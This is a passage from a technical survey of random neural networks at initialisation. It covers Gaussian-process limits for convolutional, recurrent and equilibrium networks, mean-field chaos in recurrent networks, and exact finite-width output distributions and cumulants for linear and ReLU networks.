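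with weights of variance $C_W/((2k+1)n)$. Given layer $\ell$, the values of one channel at all positions are linear combinations of the same fresh Gaussian weights, so they are jointly Gaussian, and different channels are independent. Averages over channels settle as $n$ grows, exactly as averages over units did. The recursion now has to follow the covariance between position $p$ of input $x$ and position $p'$ of input $x'$:

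$$K^{(\ell+1)}_{pp'}(x,x')=C_b+\frac{C_W}{2k+1}\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k}D_\phi\big[K^{(\ell)}_{p+\beta,\,p'+\beta}\big],$$

where $D_\phi[\cdot]$ is the one-layer formula applied to the two variances and the covariance at those positions. Every closed form for $D_\phi$ therefore carries over.

Suppose that the output layer has a separate weight for each position. The output covariance then needs only the terms with $p=p'$, and the recursion for those terms never refers to any others. But weight sharing affects only the terms with $p\ne p'$. A network with a separate filter at every position therefore has the same limit. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, conclude that translation equivariance plays no role in Bayesian prediction with infinitely many channels. (A layer is translation equivariant if shifting its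 input shifts its activity by the same amount.)

In a ReLU network without biases, a pixel influences positions up to $kL$ away after $L$ convolutions. If two signals each have one bright pixel, $s$ positions apart, and $s>2kL$, then no position is active for both signals. The kernel therefore gives them a covariance of exactly zero, even though one is a shifted copy of the other.

With pooling, where the network averages each channel over all positions before the output, the output covariance becomes an average over all pairs $(p,p')$. If boundaries are periodic, shifting a signal then has no effect on the kernel, and the two signals above have correlation 1. Pooling requires much more computation, because $32\times32$ images have 1,024 positions and so about a million position pairs for every pair of images. For such cases, Novak and colleagues estimate the kernel by Monte Carlo from randomly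 drawn finite networks.

### Recurrent and deep networks of the same width

A recurrent network applies one matrix at every step:

$$h^{(a)}=W\phi(h^{(a-1)})+b,\qquad a=1,2,\dots$$

The input enters at step 0 through separate weights. Conditioning on $h^{(a-1)}$ no longer leaves the distribution of $W$ unchanged, because $W$ helped to produce $h^{(a-1)}$. Physicists nevertheless used to treat $W$ and $h^{(a-1)}$ as independent, an assumption that Amari called "local chaos". *Random Recurrent Neural Networks Dynamics* says this assumption "may look entirely wrong at first glance" and supports it with a proof for large networks.

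One can see why it works by splitting the vector $\phi(h^{(a-1)})$ into a combination of the earlier vectors $\phi(h^{(0)}),\dots,\phi(h^{(a-2)})$ and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The effect of $W$ on the earlier vectors is already known, because it produced the earlier states. Its effect on the remainder is a new Gaussian vector, independent of the past, because a Gaussian matrix acts independently on perpendicular vectors. Each state is therefore a combination of earlier states plus fresh Gaussian noise. As $n$ grows, the coefficients become deterministic, and the history of each unit becomes a Gaussian process in time. Its covariance between steps $a$ and $b$ is

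$$K^{(a,b)}=C_b+C_W\,D_\phi\big(K^{(a-1,a-1)},K^{(b-1,b-1)},K^{(a-1,b-1)}\big).$$

Segadlo, Epping and colleagues (2021), in *Unified field theoretical approach to deep and recurrent neuronal networks*, derive this equation and the deep recursion from one calculation. The equations for the two architectures differ only in a factor multiplying the right-hand side. In a recurrent network this factor is 1 for all pairs of steps, whereas in a deep network with weights and biases drawn independently for each layer it is 1 for $a=b$ and 0 otherwise. For $a=b$ the equations are identical and involve no pairs with $a \neq b$. A recurrent network read out at one step therefore has the same Gaussian process as a deep network with that many layers, and the same Bayesian predictions.

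The steps of a recurrent network can be correlated, whereas the corresponding layers of a deep network are independent of one another. For ReLU with $C_W=2$ and no biases, the correlation between step $a$ and any later step is $\kappa$ applied $a$ times to zero, so it rises with $a$ exactly as the correlation of orthogonal inputs rises with depth. For an odd activation without biases, the recurrent correlations vanish if the input enters only at the start. When they don't vanish, they affect the kernel of a network that reads a sequence and gives an output at every step.

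At finite width, deep and recurrent networks differ even at a single step. Segadlo and colleagues computed, to order $1/n$, how much the variance of the preactivations fluctuates between draws of the weights. Each step adds a random error and, for ReLU, multiplies the errors from earlier steps by $C_W/2$. These errors are independent across the layers of a deep network but positively correlated across the steps of a recurrent one. With $C_W=1.2$ and $C_b=0.2$, their formula implies that the fluctuations in a recurrent network eventually have about 1.5 times the variance of those in a deep network if each step draws new biases. With fixed biases the factor is 4, because the network settles into a constant state and repeats the same error at every step. In their simulations, recurrent networks also approached the Gaussian limit more slowly than deep ones after about 15 steps. Some finite recurrent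 networks became unstable at settings where the infinite-width theory predicts stability.

### Equilibrium networks

If $W$ is small enough, repeating the same step leads to a fixed state. A deep equilibrium model uses this state as its hidden layer. It solves

$$h^*=\phi(Wh^*+Ux),$$

so it is a network of infinite depth in which all layers share one matrix and receive the input again. Let $K^{(1)}$ be the covariance of the entries of $Ux$. At infinite width, the covariance $K^*$ of the preactivations solves

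$$K^*(x,x')=K^{(1)}(x,x')+C_W\,D_\phi\big[K^*\big](x,x').$$

An equilibrium network takes the depth to infinity first and the width afterwards, whereas this equation comes from the opposite order. The order matters in ordinary deep networks, as a later section explains. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Wide Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* that it does not matter for equilibrium networks if $C_W<1/8$. The largest singular value of $W$ tends to $2\sqrt{C_W}$ as the width grows. If this limit is below 1 and the activation has slope at most 1, each step shrinks the distance to the fixed state by at least a constant factor, which is the same for all large widths. The error from stopping after $\ell$ steps therefore shrinks exponentially with $\ell$ at a rate that does not depend on the width, so the two limits can be exchanged.

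In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the iteration converged in about 25 steps at various widths. Across 10,000 random tanh networks of width 1,000, the distribution function of an output differed from the Gaussian one by at most 0.0056. They also prove that the limiting kernel matrix is invertible for distinct inputs of length one if the activation is not a polynomial. An ordinary deep ReLU kernel loses invertibility as its correlations tend to 1.

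But the condition $C_W<1/8$ makes the recurrence weak. For ReLU and inputs of equal length with correlation $\rho_1$, the equilibrium correlation solves

$$\rho^*=\Big(1-\frac{C_W}2\Big)\rho_1+\frac{C_W}2\,\kappa(\rho^*).$$

At $C_W=1/8$, orthogonal inputs have $\rho^*\approx0.021$ and an output correlation of about 0.329. A single hidden layer gives 0.318, so the infinitely many extra layers raise the correlation by only about 0.01.

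### The dynamic mean-field equation

With stronger weights, the state of a recurrent network may never settle. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers solved a model of this kind in 1988. It has $n$ units that evolve in continuous time,

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt}=-h_i+\sum_{j=1}^nJ_{ij}\,\phi(h_j),$$

with independent Gaussian couplings $J_{ij}$ of variance $g^2/n$, so $g^2$ plays the part of $C_W$. Nothing in the model is random once the couplings are drawn. Crisanti and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks*, give a full account of the theory.

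Let $\Delta(\tau)$ be the autocovariance of $h_i$ at time lag $\tau$ in the stationary state, and $\Delta_0=\Delta(0)$. For large $n$, the sum over $j$ behaves as a Gaussian signal with autocovariance $g^2D_\phi(\Delta_0,\Delta_0,\Delta(\tau))$. Writing the equation of motion at two times, multiplying and averaging gives

$$\Delta-\Delta''=g^2D_\phi(\Delta_0,\Delta_0,\Delta).$$

The first-derivative terms cancel because the lag increases with one time and decreases with the other. The right-hand side is the one-layer formula with two times in place of two inputs.

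The equation can be written as $\Delta''=-V'(\Delta)$, with

$$V(\Delta)=-\frac{\Delta^2}2+g^2\int_0^\Delta D_\phi(\Delta_0,\Delta_0,c)\,dc.$$

This is Newton's law for a particle at position $\Delta$ and time $\tau$ in the potential $V$. The particle starts at rest at $\Delta_0$, because an autocovariance is an even function. For an odd activation, correlations die out if the particle comes to rest on the hilltop at $\Delta=0$. Conservation of energy then requires $V(\Delta_0)=0$, which determines $\Delta_0$, and

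$$\tau=\int_{\Delta(\tau)}^{\Delta_0}\frac{dc}{\sqrt{-2V(c)}}.$$

So one integral remains between the potential and the autocovariance.

For odd saturating activations such as tanh and erf, the activity dies out if $g\,\phi'(0)<1$. The threshold, $C_W=1/\phi'(0)^2$, is the end of the edge of chaos. Above it, the equation has constant and periodic solutions as well as one that decays to zero. Crisanti and Sompolinsky ruled out the constant and periodic solutions by considering two copies of the same network. Small differences between the copies make every solution unstable except the decaying one. The network is then chaotic, and nearby states separate exponentially, at a rate of about $(g-1)^2/2$ for tanh just above the threshold.

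### Which parts are explicit

For erf the arcsine kernel gives the whole potential. With $S=\Delta_0+\tfrac12$,

$$V(\Delta)=-\frac{\Delta^2}2+\frac{2g^2}\pi\Big[\Delta\arcsin\frac\Delta S+\sqrt{S^2-\Delta^2}-S\Big].$$

The condition $V(\Delta_0)=0$ is linear in $g^2$, so we can choose the variance and solve for the coupling. A variance of one requires $g\approx1.50$, compared with a threshold of $\sqrt\pi/2\approx0.89$. At this coupling, the autocovariance falls by a factor of $e$ every 4.9 time units at long lags. Finding the full curve still requires evaluating the integral for $\tau$ numerically.

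Tanh has no known formula for $D_\phi$, but the potential simplifies just above the threshold at $g=1$. With $\sigma=g-1$, the leading terms are $V\approx(\Delta^4-\sigma^2\Delta^2)/6$. The integral is then elementary:

$$\Delta(\tau)\approx\sigma\,\mathrm{sech}\Big(\frac{\sigma\tau}{\sqrt3}\Big).$$

As $g$ falls to 1, the fluctuations shrink to zero and their timescale diverges. At very strong coupling nearly every unit is saturated, so the arcsine kernel of the sign function applies. The variance is then about $2(1-2/\pi)g^2\approx0.73g^2$, and the decay time at long lags tends to 2.8. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) solves the equation numerically at general $g$ and compares the solution with these two limits.

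*Predictable Mean-Field Chaos in Random Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yadav, Shaidurov and Kadmon, 2026) shows that, for smooth activations that are not odd, the potential near the onset of chaos is cubic instead of quartic. Integrating the equation then gives $\Delta(\tau)-\Delta(\infty)\propto\mathrm{sech}^2(\tau/2\tau_\infty)$, where $\tau_\infty$ is the decay time at long lags. The constant $\Delta(\infty)$ is positive because each unit fluctuates around its own non-zero average.

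*Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks* (2015) places the onset of chaos for ReLU at $g=\sqrt2$, which is the edge $C_W=2$ of deep ReLU networks. Above this value the activity stays bounded only if the couplings are sufficiently inhibitory on average. Because of its kink, ReLU follows yet another law near the onset. With $\epsilon=g^2/2-1$, the share of the variance that fluctuates in time grows as $\epsilon^2$, whereas for a smooth threshold activation such as the square of ReLU it grows as $\epsilon$, measured from that activation's own onset. Expansions for weak fluctuations do not apply to the network of *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024), which obeys the same equation with a different activation, because chaos sets in abruptly there.

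### Finite networks and prediction from one unit

The transition to chaos is sharp only in infinitely large networks. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes an intermediate range of couplings in which a finite network behaves chaotically for a long time and then settles. A finite network can also jump between solutions of the mean-field equation when there are several, and *Large Deviations Approach to Random Recurrent Neuronal Networks* (van Meegen, Kühn and Helias, 2020) identified a regime where this happens.

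Yadav and colleagues asked whether the past of a single unit determines its future. In the mean-field theory this depends on the power spectrum $\tilde\Delta(\omega)$, the Fourier transform of the autocovariance. The past determines the future exactly when

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{\ln\tilde\Delta(\omega)}{1+\omega^2}\,d\omega=-\infty,$$

which requires a spectrum that falls very fast at high frequency.

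For erf, the arcsine formula is singular at $\Delta=S$, which is larger than any value the autocovariance takes. The spectrum therefore falls exponentially, the integral diverges, and the future is predictable in principle even though the network is chaotic. For tanh, the singularity is at $\Delta_0$, and the spectrum falls only as $\exp(-\text{const}\cdot\omega^{2/3})$. For ReLU, it falls as $\omega^{-6}$. The integral is finite in both cases, so even an exact record of the past does not determine the future. The approximation near the onset does not show this difference, because it gives a hyperbolic secant, whose spectrum falls exponentially, for every odd activation.

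Real measurements have finite resolution. Yadav and colleagues expand a unit's past in independent components, ordered by how fine a detail of the signal each requires. Forecasts stay accurate for a time that grows only logarithmically with the number of components resolved. They use this method to forecast units in finite networks from each unit's past alone, without knowing the couplings.

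## The exact output distribution for a single input at finite width

Most of the results so far are for infinitely wide networks. At finite width, the variance that each layer passes to the next is random, but for a single input it is just one positive number. If the network has no biases and its activation function is homogeneous, this number is a product of independent factors with simple distributions, which gives the exact distribution of the output at every width and depth.

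### Factoring out the length of each layer

Fix an input $x$ and set $C_b=0$. Let $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ be the variance of the units of layer $\ell$ given the earlier layers. In the first layer it is the constant $q=C_W\|x\|^2/n_0$. Given $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$, the preactivations of layer $\ell$ are $\sqrt{\Sigma^{(\ell)}}\,g_j$, where the $g_j$ are independent standard Gaussians. Because $\phi$ is homogeneous, the factor $\sqrt{\Sigma^{(\ell)}}$ comes out of it, and

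$$\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}=\frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n\phi\big(\sqrt{\Sigma^{(\ell)}}\,g_j\big)^2=\Sigma^{(\ell)}A_\ell,\qquad A_\ell=\frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n\phi(g_j)^2.$$

The $g_j$ have the same distribution whatever the earlier layers produced, so the factors $A_1,\dots,A_L$ are independent. The output is

$$f(x)=\sqrt{q\,A_1A_2\cdots A_L}\;Z,$$

where $Z$ is one more independent standard Gaussian. In geometric terms, a Gaussian weight matrix treats all directions alike, so a layer influences the next one only through the length of its vector of activations. Nica and Ortmann credit this product form to work that Hanin and Nica published in 2020.

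For a linear network with $C_W=1$, the factor $A_\ell$ is $\chi^2_n/n$, where the chi-squared variable $\chi^2_n$ is the sum of the squares of $n$ independent standard Gaussians. The absolute-value activation gives the same factor because $|g|^2=g^2$, so at a single input an absolute-value network has exactly the same output distribution as a linear network.

### Linear networks

With one hidden layer of width 2, $A_1$ is half of $\chi^2_2$, which is an exponential variable with mean one. The output is a Gaussian whose variance is $q$ times this variable, so its characteristic function is

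$$\mathbb E\big[e^{itf}\big]=\mathbb E\big[e^{-t^2qA_1/2}\big]=\frac1{1+qt^2/2}.$$

This corresponds to the Laplace density $e^{-|f|/\lambda}/(2\lambda)$ with $\lambda=\sqrt{q/2}$. An output with this distribution is more than five standard deviations from zero about once in 1,200 draws, compared with once in 1.7 million for a Gaussian.

In general, let $\lambda$ be the length of $x$ times the standard deviations of the weights in all the layers. The first section called this $\kappa$, which now denotes the correlation map. For one hidden layer of width $n$, the characteristic function of the output is $(1+\lambda^2t^2)^{-n/2}$. At even widths, the output is distributed as a sum of $n/2$ independent Laplace variables, one for each pair of hidden units. At width 4, for example, the density is $(1+|f|/\lambda)\,e^{-|f|/\lambda}/(4\lambda)$. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan point out that the Gaussian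 limit then follows from the central limit theorem applied to this sum.

For deeper networks with hidden widths $n_1,\dots,n_L$, the product form becomes

$$f^2=\lambda^2\,\chi^2_1\,\chi^2_{n_1}\cdots\chi^2_{n_L},$$

with all the chi-squared variables independent. A natural way to handle a product is to compute its moments, because the moments of independent factors multiply. Since $\mathbb E[(\chi^2_n)^s]=2^s\,\Gamma(\tfrac n2+s)/\Gamma(\tfrac n2)$, every moment of $f^2$ is a power times a product of Gamma functions. The Meijer G-function needed here is the one that turns such a product back into a function:

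$$G(z\,|\,b_1,\dots,b_p)=\frac1{2\pi i}\int z^{-s}\,\Gamma(b_1+s)\cdots\Gamma(b_p+s)\,ds,\qquad \int_0^\infty z^{s-1}G(z)\,dz=\prod_{j=1}^p\Gamma(b_j+s).$$

The contour runs parallel to the imaginary axis, to the right of all the poles. With one parameter, $G(z\,|\,0)=e^{-z}$, and with two it is a Bessel function times a power. For a single output, the density is

$$p_{\rm lin}(f)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2^{L+1}\pi\lambda^2}\;\prod_\ell\Gamma(n_\ell/2)}\;G\!\left(\frac{f^2}{2^{L+1}\lambda^2}\;\Big|\;0,\tfrac{n_1-1}2,\dots,\tfrac{n_L-1}2\right).$$

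### Integrating out one layer

The proof in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* is by induction, removing one layer at a time. Let $h$ be the vector of preactivations in layer $\ell$, with $N$ components, and $y$ the vector in the next layer, with $M$ components. The induction hypothesis is that the density of $h$ is a constant times $G(\|h\|^2/(2^\ell\lambda_\ell^2)\,|\,b_1,\dots,b_\ell)$, where $\lambda_\ell$ is the scale $\lambda$ computed up to layer $\ell$, $b_1=0$, and the other parameters are $(n_i-N)/2$, one for each earlier layer $i$. The first layer satisfies this because its density is Gaussian and $G(z\,|\,0)=e^{-z}$.

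1. Given $h$, the components of $y$ are independent Gaussians with variance $\sigma^2\|h\|^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weights between the two layers. The density of $y$ is an integral over $h$ whose integrand depends only on the length of $h$. In polar coordinates, the angles contribute a constant. With $t=\|h\|^2/(2^\ell\lambda_\ell^2)$, what remains is
$$\int_0^\infty t^{d-1}e^{-a/t}\,G(t\,|\,b_1,\dots,b_\ell)\,dt,\qquad d=\frac{N-M}2,\quad a=\frac{\|y\|^2}{2^{\ell+1}\lambda_{\ell+1}^2}.$$
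2. Write $e^{-a/t}$ as $\frac1{2\pi i}\int\Gamma(s)(a/t)^{-s}ds$ and exchange the two integrals. The integral over $t$ is now a moment of the G-function, equal to $\prod_j\Gamma(b_j+d+s)$.
3. The remaining integral over $s$ is the definition of $G(a\,|\,0,b_1+d,\dots,b_\ell+d)$. The new parameters are 0 and $(n_i-M)/2$ for all layers up to $\ell$, so the formula has the same form one layer deeper.

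Each layer therefore adds one Gamma factor, whatever its width. In the supplemental material, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan give a similar induction for the characteristic function, and a second proof that treats all layers together. The second proof takes the ratios of the lengths of successive layers as new variables. The integrals then separate, which is the same factorisation of the norm. The result for linear networks was already known in random matrix theory, because the output of a linear network is a product of Gaussian matrices applied to a vector.

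The order of the hidden layers doesn't affect the output distribution at one input, since the factors of a product commute. In a linear network with a layer of width 2 between two layers of width 100, the wide layers contribute factors close to one, so the output has nearly the Laplace distribution of a network with a single hidden layer of width 2. At unit variance, its fourth cumulant is 3.24, compared with 3 for the Laplace distribution and 0.18 for a network with three layers of width 100. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan plotted this case and found the distribution closer to that of a uniformly narrow network than to that of a wide one.

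The weight variances of the layers also matter only through their product, so one can adjust them in any combination of layers to give the prior a chosen output variance. If every weight has variance one, a common choice in Bayesian work, a ReLU network with three hidden layers of width 100 has an output variance of $50^3=125{,}000$ for an input of length one.

### ReLU networks as mixtures of linear networks

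A ReLU unit passes on its preactivation if it is positive and otherwise contributes nothing. The sign of a Gaussian variable is independent of its size, so each unit is active with probability one half, and an active unit contributes the same squared Gaussian as a linear unit. If $K_\ell$ units of layer $\ell$ are active, then with $C_W=2$

$$A_\ell=\frac2n\,\chi^2_{K_\ell},\qquad K_\ell\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n,\tfrac12).$$

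Given the numbers of active units, the output has the distribution of a linear network with hidden widths $K_1,\dots,K_L$ and the same weight variances. If any layer has no active unit, the output is exactly zero. Averaging over the binomial distributions gives the formula

$$p_{\rm ReLU}(f)=\big[1-(1-2^{-n})^L\big]\,\delta(f)+\sum_{k_1=1}^n\cdots\sum_{k_L=1}^n\;\prod_{\ell=1}^L\frac{\binom n{k_\ell}}{2^n}\;p_{\rm lin}(f;k_1,\dots,k_L),$$

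where $\delta(f)$ stands for a point mass at zero and all the linear densities have the same $\lambda$.

For one hidden layer of width 2 and $q=1$, $\lambda=1$ and the output distribution has three terms. With probability $1/4$ no unit is active and the output is zero. With probability $1/2$ one unit is active and the output has density $K_0(|f|)/\pi$, where $K_0$ is a Bessel function that diverges at zero. With probability $1/4$ both are active and the output has the Laplace density $\tfrac12e^{-|f|}$. The variances of the three cases are 0, 1 and 2, so the total variance is $\tfrac12+\tfrac24=1$, as expected.

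The point mass at zero is negligible in wide networks but not in deep, narrow ones. At width 10, each layer has no active unit with probability $1/1024$, so a network with 100 hidden layers outputs zero at any particular input with probability 9.3%.

### Moments and the fourth cumulant

The product form gives every even moment at once:

$$\mathbb E[f^{2k}]=(2k-1)!!\;q^k\;\mathbb E[A^k]^L,$$

where $(2k-1)!!=1\cdot3\cdots(2k-1)$ is the corresponding moment of a standard Gaussian, and $A$ has the common distribution of the $A_\ell$ when all layers have width $n$. For a linear network, $\mathbb E[A^k]$ is the product of $1+2j/n$ for $j=0,\dots,k-1$. For ReLU it requires the moments of a binomial variable. The first three values are

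$$\mathbb E[A]=1,\qquad \mathbb E[A^2]=1+\frac5n,\qquad \mathbb E[A^3]=1+\frac{15}n+\frac{44}{n^2}.$$

The number 5 comes from one unit. The normalised ReLU has $\mathbb E[\phi(g)^2]=1$ and $\mathbb E[\phi(g)^4]=6$, so the variance of $\phi(g)^2$ is 5, and averaging over $n$ units divides it by $n$. With $q=1$, the fourth moment is $3(1+5/n)^L$ and the fourth cumulant is

$$3\left[\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^L-1\right].$$

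For a linear network, the constant 5 becomes 2. For a leaky ReLU with slope $a$ for negative inputs, it becomes $6(1+a^4)/(1+a^2)^2-1$, which is about 4.9 at $a=0.1$.

The correlation between the squares of two outputs, which the first section gave for one hidden layer, is $V/(2+3V)$ at any depth, with $V=(1+5/n)^L-1$. The table gives these values at width 100 and $q=1$.

| Hidden layers | Fourth cumulant, linear | Fourth cumulant, ReLU | Sixth moment relative to a Gaussian, ReLU | Correlation of two squared outputs, ReLU |
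|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 1.33 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1.78 | 0.081 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.43 | 3.15 | 0.139 |
| 32 | 2.65 | 11.3 | 99 | 0.283 |

At width 100, the output of a shallow network is therefore nearly Gaussian, but that of a 32-layer network is not. When depth grows in proportion to width, the product $A_1\cdots A_L$ tends to a log-normal variable, as a later section discusses.

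### Tails that grow heavier with depth

The tail also follows from the product of chi-squared variables. The density of a chi-squared variable falls as $e^{-x/2}$, up to a power of $x$. For $f^2/\lambda^2$ to be very large, the $L+1$ factors must have a large product, and the most likely way to achieve this is for all of them to be equally large. Each is then about $(|f|/\lambda)^{2/(L+1)}$, so up to a power of $|f|$

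$$p(f)\approx\exp\!\left[-\frac{L+1}2\left(\frac{|f|}\lambda\right)^{2/(L+1)}\right].$$

The power of $|f|$ in the exponent is 2 with no hidden layer (the Gaussian case), 1 with one hidden layer (as in the Laplace density), $2/3$ with two, and $1/2$ with three. Width affects only $\lambda$ and the power of $|f|$ that multiplies the exponential. ReLU networks have the same exponent because all the linear networks in the mixture share the same $\lambda$.

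Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan derive the tail exponent from the moments. By Stirling's formula, the $m$-th root of $\mathbb E|f|^m$ grows as $m^{(L+1)/2}$, which is the growth rate for a tail of this type. Vladimirova and others had proved the same exponent in 2019 for a wider class of ReLU-like activations, without deriving the density.

In a wide network, this form of the tail appears only far from the centre. The chi-squared variables from the hidden layers have mean $n$ and contribute as much as the Gaussian factor only when $|f|$ exceeds about $\sqrt n$ standard deviations, or ten at width 100. Closer to the centre, the density is higher than a Gaussian's near zero, lower between about 0.7 and 2.3 standard deviations, and higher again beyond that. For a linear network, each hidden layer raises the density at zero by a factor of $\mathbb E[A^{-1/2}]$, which is 1.77 at width 2 and about 1.008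 at width 100.

### Checks by simulation, and the cost of the formula

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan tested both formulas on networks with one, two and three hidden layers and widths from 1 to 100. For each case they sampled the weights of $10^8$ networks and compared the histogram of outputs with the exact density. The two agreed apart from sampling noise. A sample of this size cannot test events much rarer than one in ten million, so only the proof supports the formulas in the far tail.

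The ReLU formula took much longer to evaluate than the networks took to simulate. At width 100, the mixture has 100 terms with one hidden layer, 10,000 with two and 1,000,000 with three. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan dropped every term whose weight, the product of its binomial weights over the layers, was below $2^{-52}$, which left 77, 4,537 and 208,243 terms. Evaluating the formula then took 24 seconds, 3.5 hours and 153 hours, respectively.

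One can avoid the sum over mixtures. The moments of the non-zero part of the output factor into one sum per layer, even for a complex exponent $s$:

$$M(s)=\big(2^{(L+1)/2}\lambda\big)^s\,\frac{\Gamma(\frac{1+s}2)}{\sqrt\pi}\left[\frac1{2^n}\sum_{k=1}^n\binom nk\frac{\Gamma(\frac{k+s}2)}{\Gamma(\frac k2)}\right]^L.$$

The density for $f\neq0$ is then the single integral

$$p(f)=\frac1{4\pi i}\int_{-i\infty}^{i\infty}|f|^{-s-1}M(s)\,ds.$$

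Adding layers changes only the power $L$, so the work no longer multiplies with each layer.

### What each assumption contributes

With biases, the variance follows $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}=C_b+\Sigma^{(\ell)}A_\ell$. This matters little with one hidden layer, where the hidden biases only change $q$ and the output bias adds an independent Gaussian, so at width 2 the output is a Laplace variable plus a Gaussian one. From two hidden layers on, the constant $C_b$ also enters inside the product and destroys the product form, so the Meijer G-functions no longer apply. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan link the difficulty to their method's reliance on rotational invariance, but independent Gaussian biases of equal variance preserve that invariance, because the units of a layer are still independent with equal variances given the layer before.

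The moments remain computable. For ReLU with $C_W=2$, the mean $m_\ell$ of $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ grows by $C_b$ per layer, and its variance follows

$$V_{\ell+1}=\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)V_\ell+\frac5n\,m_\ell^2.$$

If the first-layer preactivations and all later biases have variance one, then at width 100 with eight hidden layers, the fourth cumulant of the output divided by its squared variance is 0.41, compared with 1.43 without biases. The ratio is smaller with biases because the variance they add in later layers passes through fewer random factors.

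With biases and non-homogeneous activations, the output distribution can still be described exactly, but by a recursion over layers. Given $\Sigma^{(\ell)}=v$, the next variance is $C_b+\frac{C_W}n\sum_j\phi(\sqrt v\,g_j)^2$, which depends on earlier layers only through $v$. A one-dimensional integral therefore gives the density of $\Sigma$ at each layer from its density at the previous one, and a final integral over Gaussians gives the output distribution. Burkholz and Dubatovka (2018), in *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*, derived the exact distribution this way for networks with Gaussian weights and biases and compared it with the infinite-width theory. Their result predates the 2021 formulas that Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan described as, to their knowledge, the first exact solutions for finite deep networks. That description is fair for closed formulas in deep ReLU networks.

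Burkholz and Dubatovka also proposed sharing parameters between ReLU units at the start of training. One way is to give paired units opposite incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. Since $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$, the network then computes a linear function until training breaks the symmetry. Its output at a single input has the same distribution as that of a linear network of half the width, so the 5 in the fourth cumulant becomes a 4. At width 100 and eight hidden layers, this lowers the cumulant from 1.43 to 1.11.

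If the activation is homogeneous of another degree, the norm still factors out, but with a different power. For $\phi(x)=x^2$, each layer squares the variance it receives, so with two hidden layers $\Sigma^{(3)}=q^4A_1^2A_2$. With $q=1$ and $C_W=1$, its mean is $27+288/n$, as in the first section. The sign function has degree zero and its square is always one, so $\Sigma$ equals $C_W$ in every layer after the first. The output of a sign network without biases is therefore exactly Gaussian at a single input, at every width and depth. For erf, tanh or GELU, the distribution of $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}/\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ depends on $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$, so the norm does not factor out and only the recursion is available.

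The restriction to one input is the most serious in practice, because Bayesian prediction requires several. Since $f(cx)=c\,f(x)$ for every $c>0$, the output at $x$ also determines the output along the ray from the origin through $x$. For two inputs in different directions, the joint output distribution also depends on the angle between their activation vectors. In a ReLU layer, this angle affects which units are active for both inputs, so the active units no longer form a single linear network.

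## Several inputs at finite width: linear networks, bottlenecks and the difficulty with ReLU

With $P$ inputs, the single random variance that determined the output distribution at one input becomes a random $P\times P$ matrix $\Sigma$, where $\Sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance between the outputs at $x_a$ and $x_b$ given the hidden layers. The entries depend on one another, and for most activation functions nobody has found a formula for their joint distribution.

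The cumulants of the outputs follow from those of $\Sigma$. Write $f_i$ for the $i$-th output unit, and let $\delta_{ij}$ be 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The fourth cumulant of four outputs is

$$\delta_{ij}\delta_{kl}\,\mathrm{Cov}[\Sigma_{12},\Sigma_{34}]+\delta_{ik}\delta_{jl}\,\mathrm{Cov}[\Sigma_{13},\Sigma_{24}]+\delta_{il}\delta_{jk}\,\mathrm{Cov}[\Sigma_{14},\Sigma_{23}]$$

for the outputs $f_i(x_1),f_j(x_2),f_k(x_3),f_l(x_4)$. Nica and Ortmann prove a formula of this kind for every even cumulant. It sums over all ways of pairing the outputs, and with $p$ pairs each term is a $p$-th cumulant of entries of $\Sigma$. The formula is exact for every activation function and width, so what remains is to find the statistics of $\Sigma$.

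### The fourth cumulant of a linear network

Take a linear network with $C_W=1$ and no biases, and write $K_{ab}$ for the first-layer covariance of $x_a$ and $x_b$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix at one layer, the matrix $\Sigma'$ at the next is an average of $n$ products of Gaussians with covariance $\Sigma$. The rule for the mean of a product of four Gaussians gives

$$\mathbb E[\Sigma'_{12}\Sigma'_{34}\,|\,\Sigma]=\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{34}+\frac1n\big(\Sigma_{13}\Sigma_{24}+\Sigma_{14}\Sigma_{23}\big).$$

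The right-hand side contains only the three ways of pairing the four inputs, so the recursion closes. The sum of the three averages grows by a factor $1+2/n$ per layer, and the difference between any two shrinks by a factor $1-1/n$. After $L$ hidden layers,

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\Sigma_{12},\Sigma_{34}]=v\,(K_{13}K_{24}+K_{14}K_{23})+w\,K_{12}K_{34},$$

$$v=\tfrac13\Big[\big(1+\tfrac2n\big)^L-\big(1-\tfrac1n\big)^L\Big],\qquad w=\tfrac13\Big[\big(1+\tfrac2n\big)^L+2\big(1-\tfrac1n\big)^L-3\Big].$$

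Nica and Ortmann published this solution in 2026. To first order in $1/n$, $v = L/n$ and $w = 0$, so a first-order expansion omits the pairing $K_{12}K_{34}$. The leading term of $w$ is $L(L-1)/n^2$, which is small in shallow networks and comparable to $v$ once the depth is comparable to the width.

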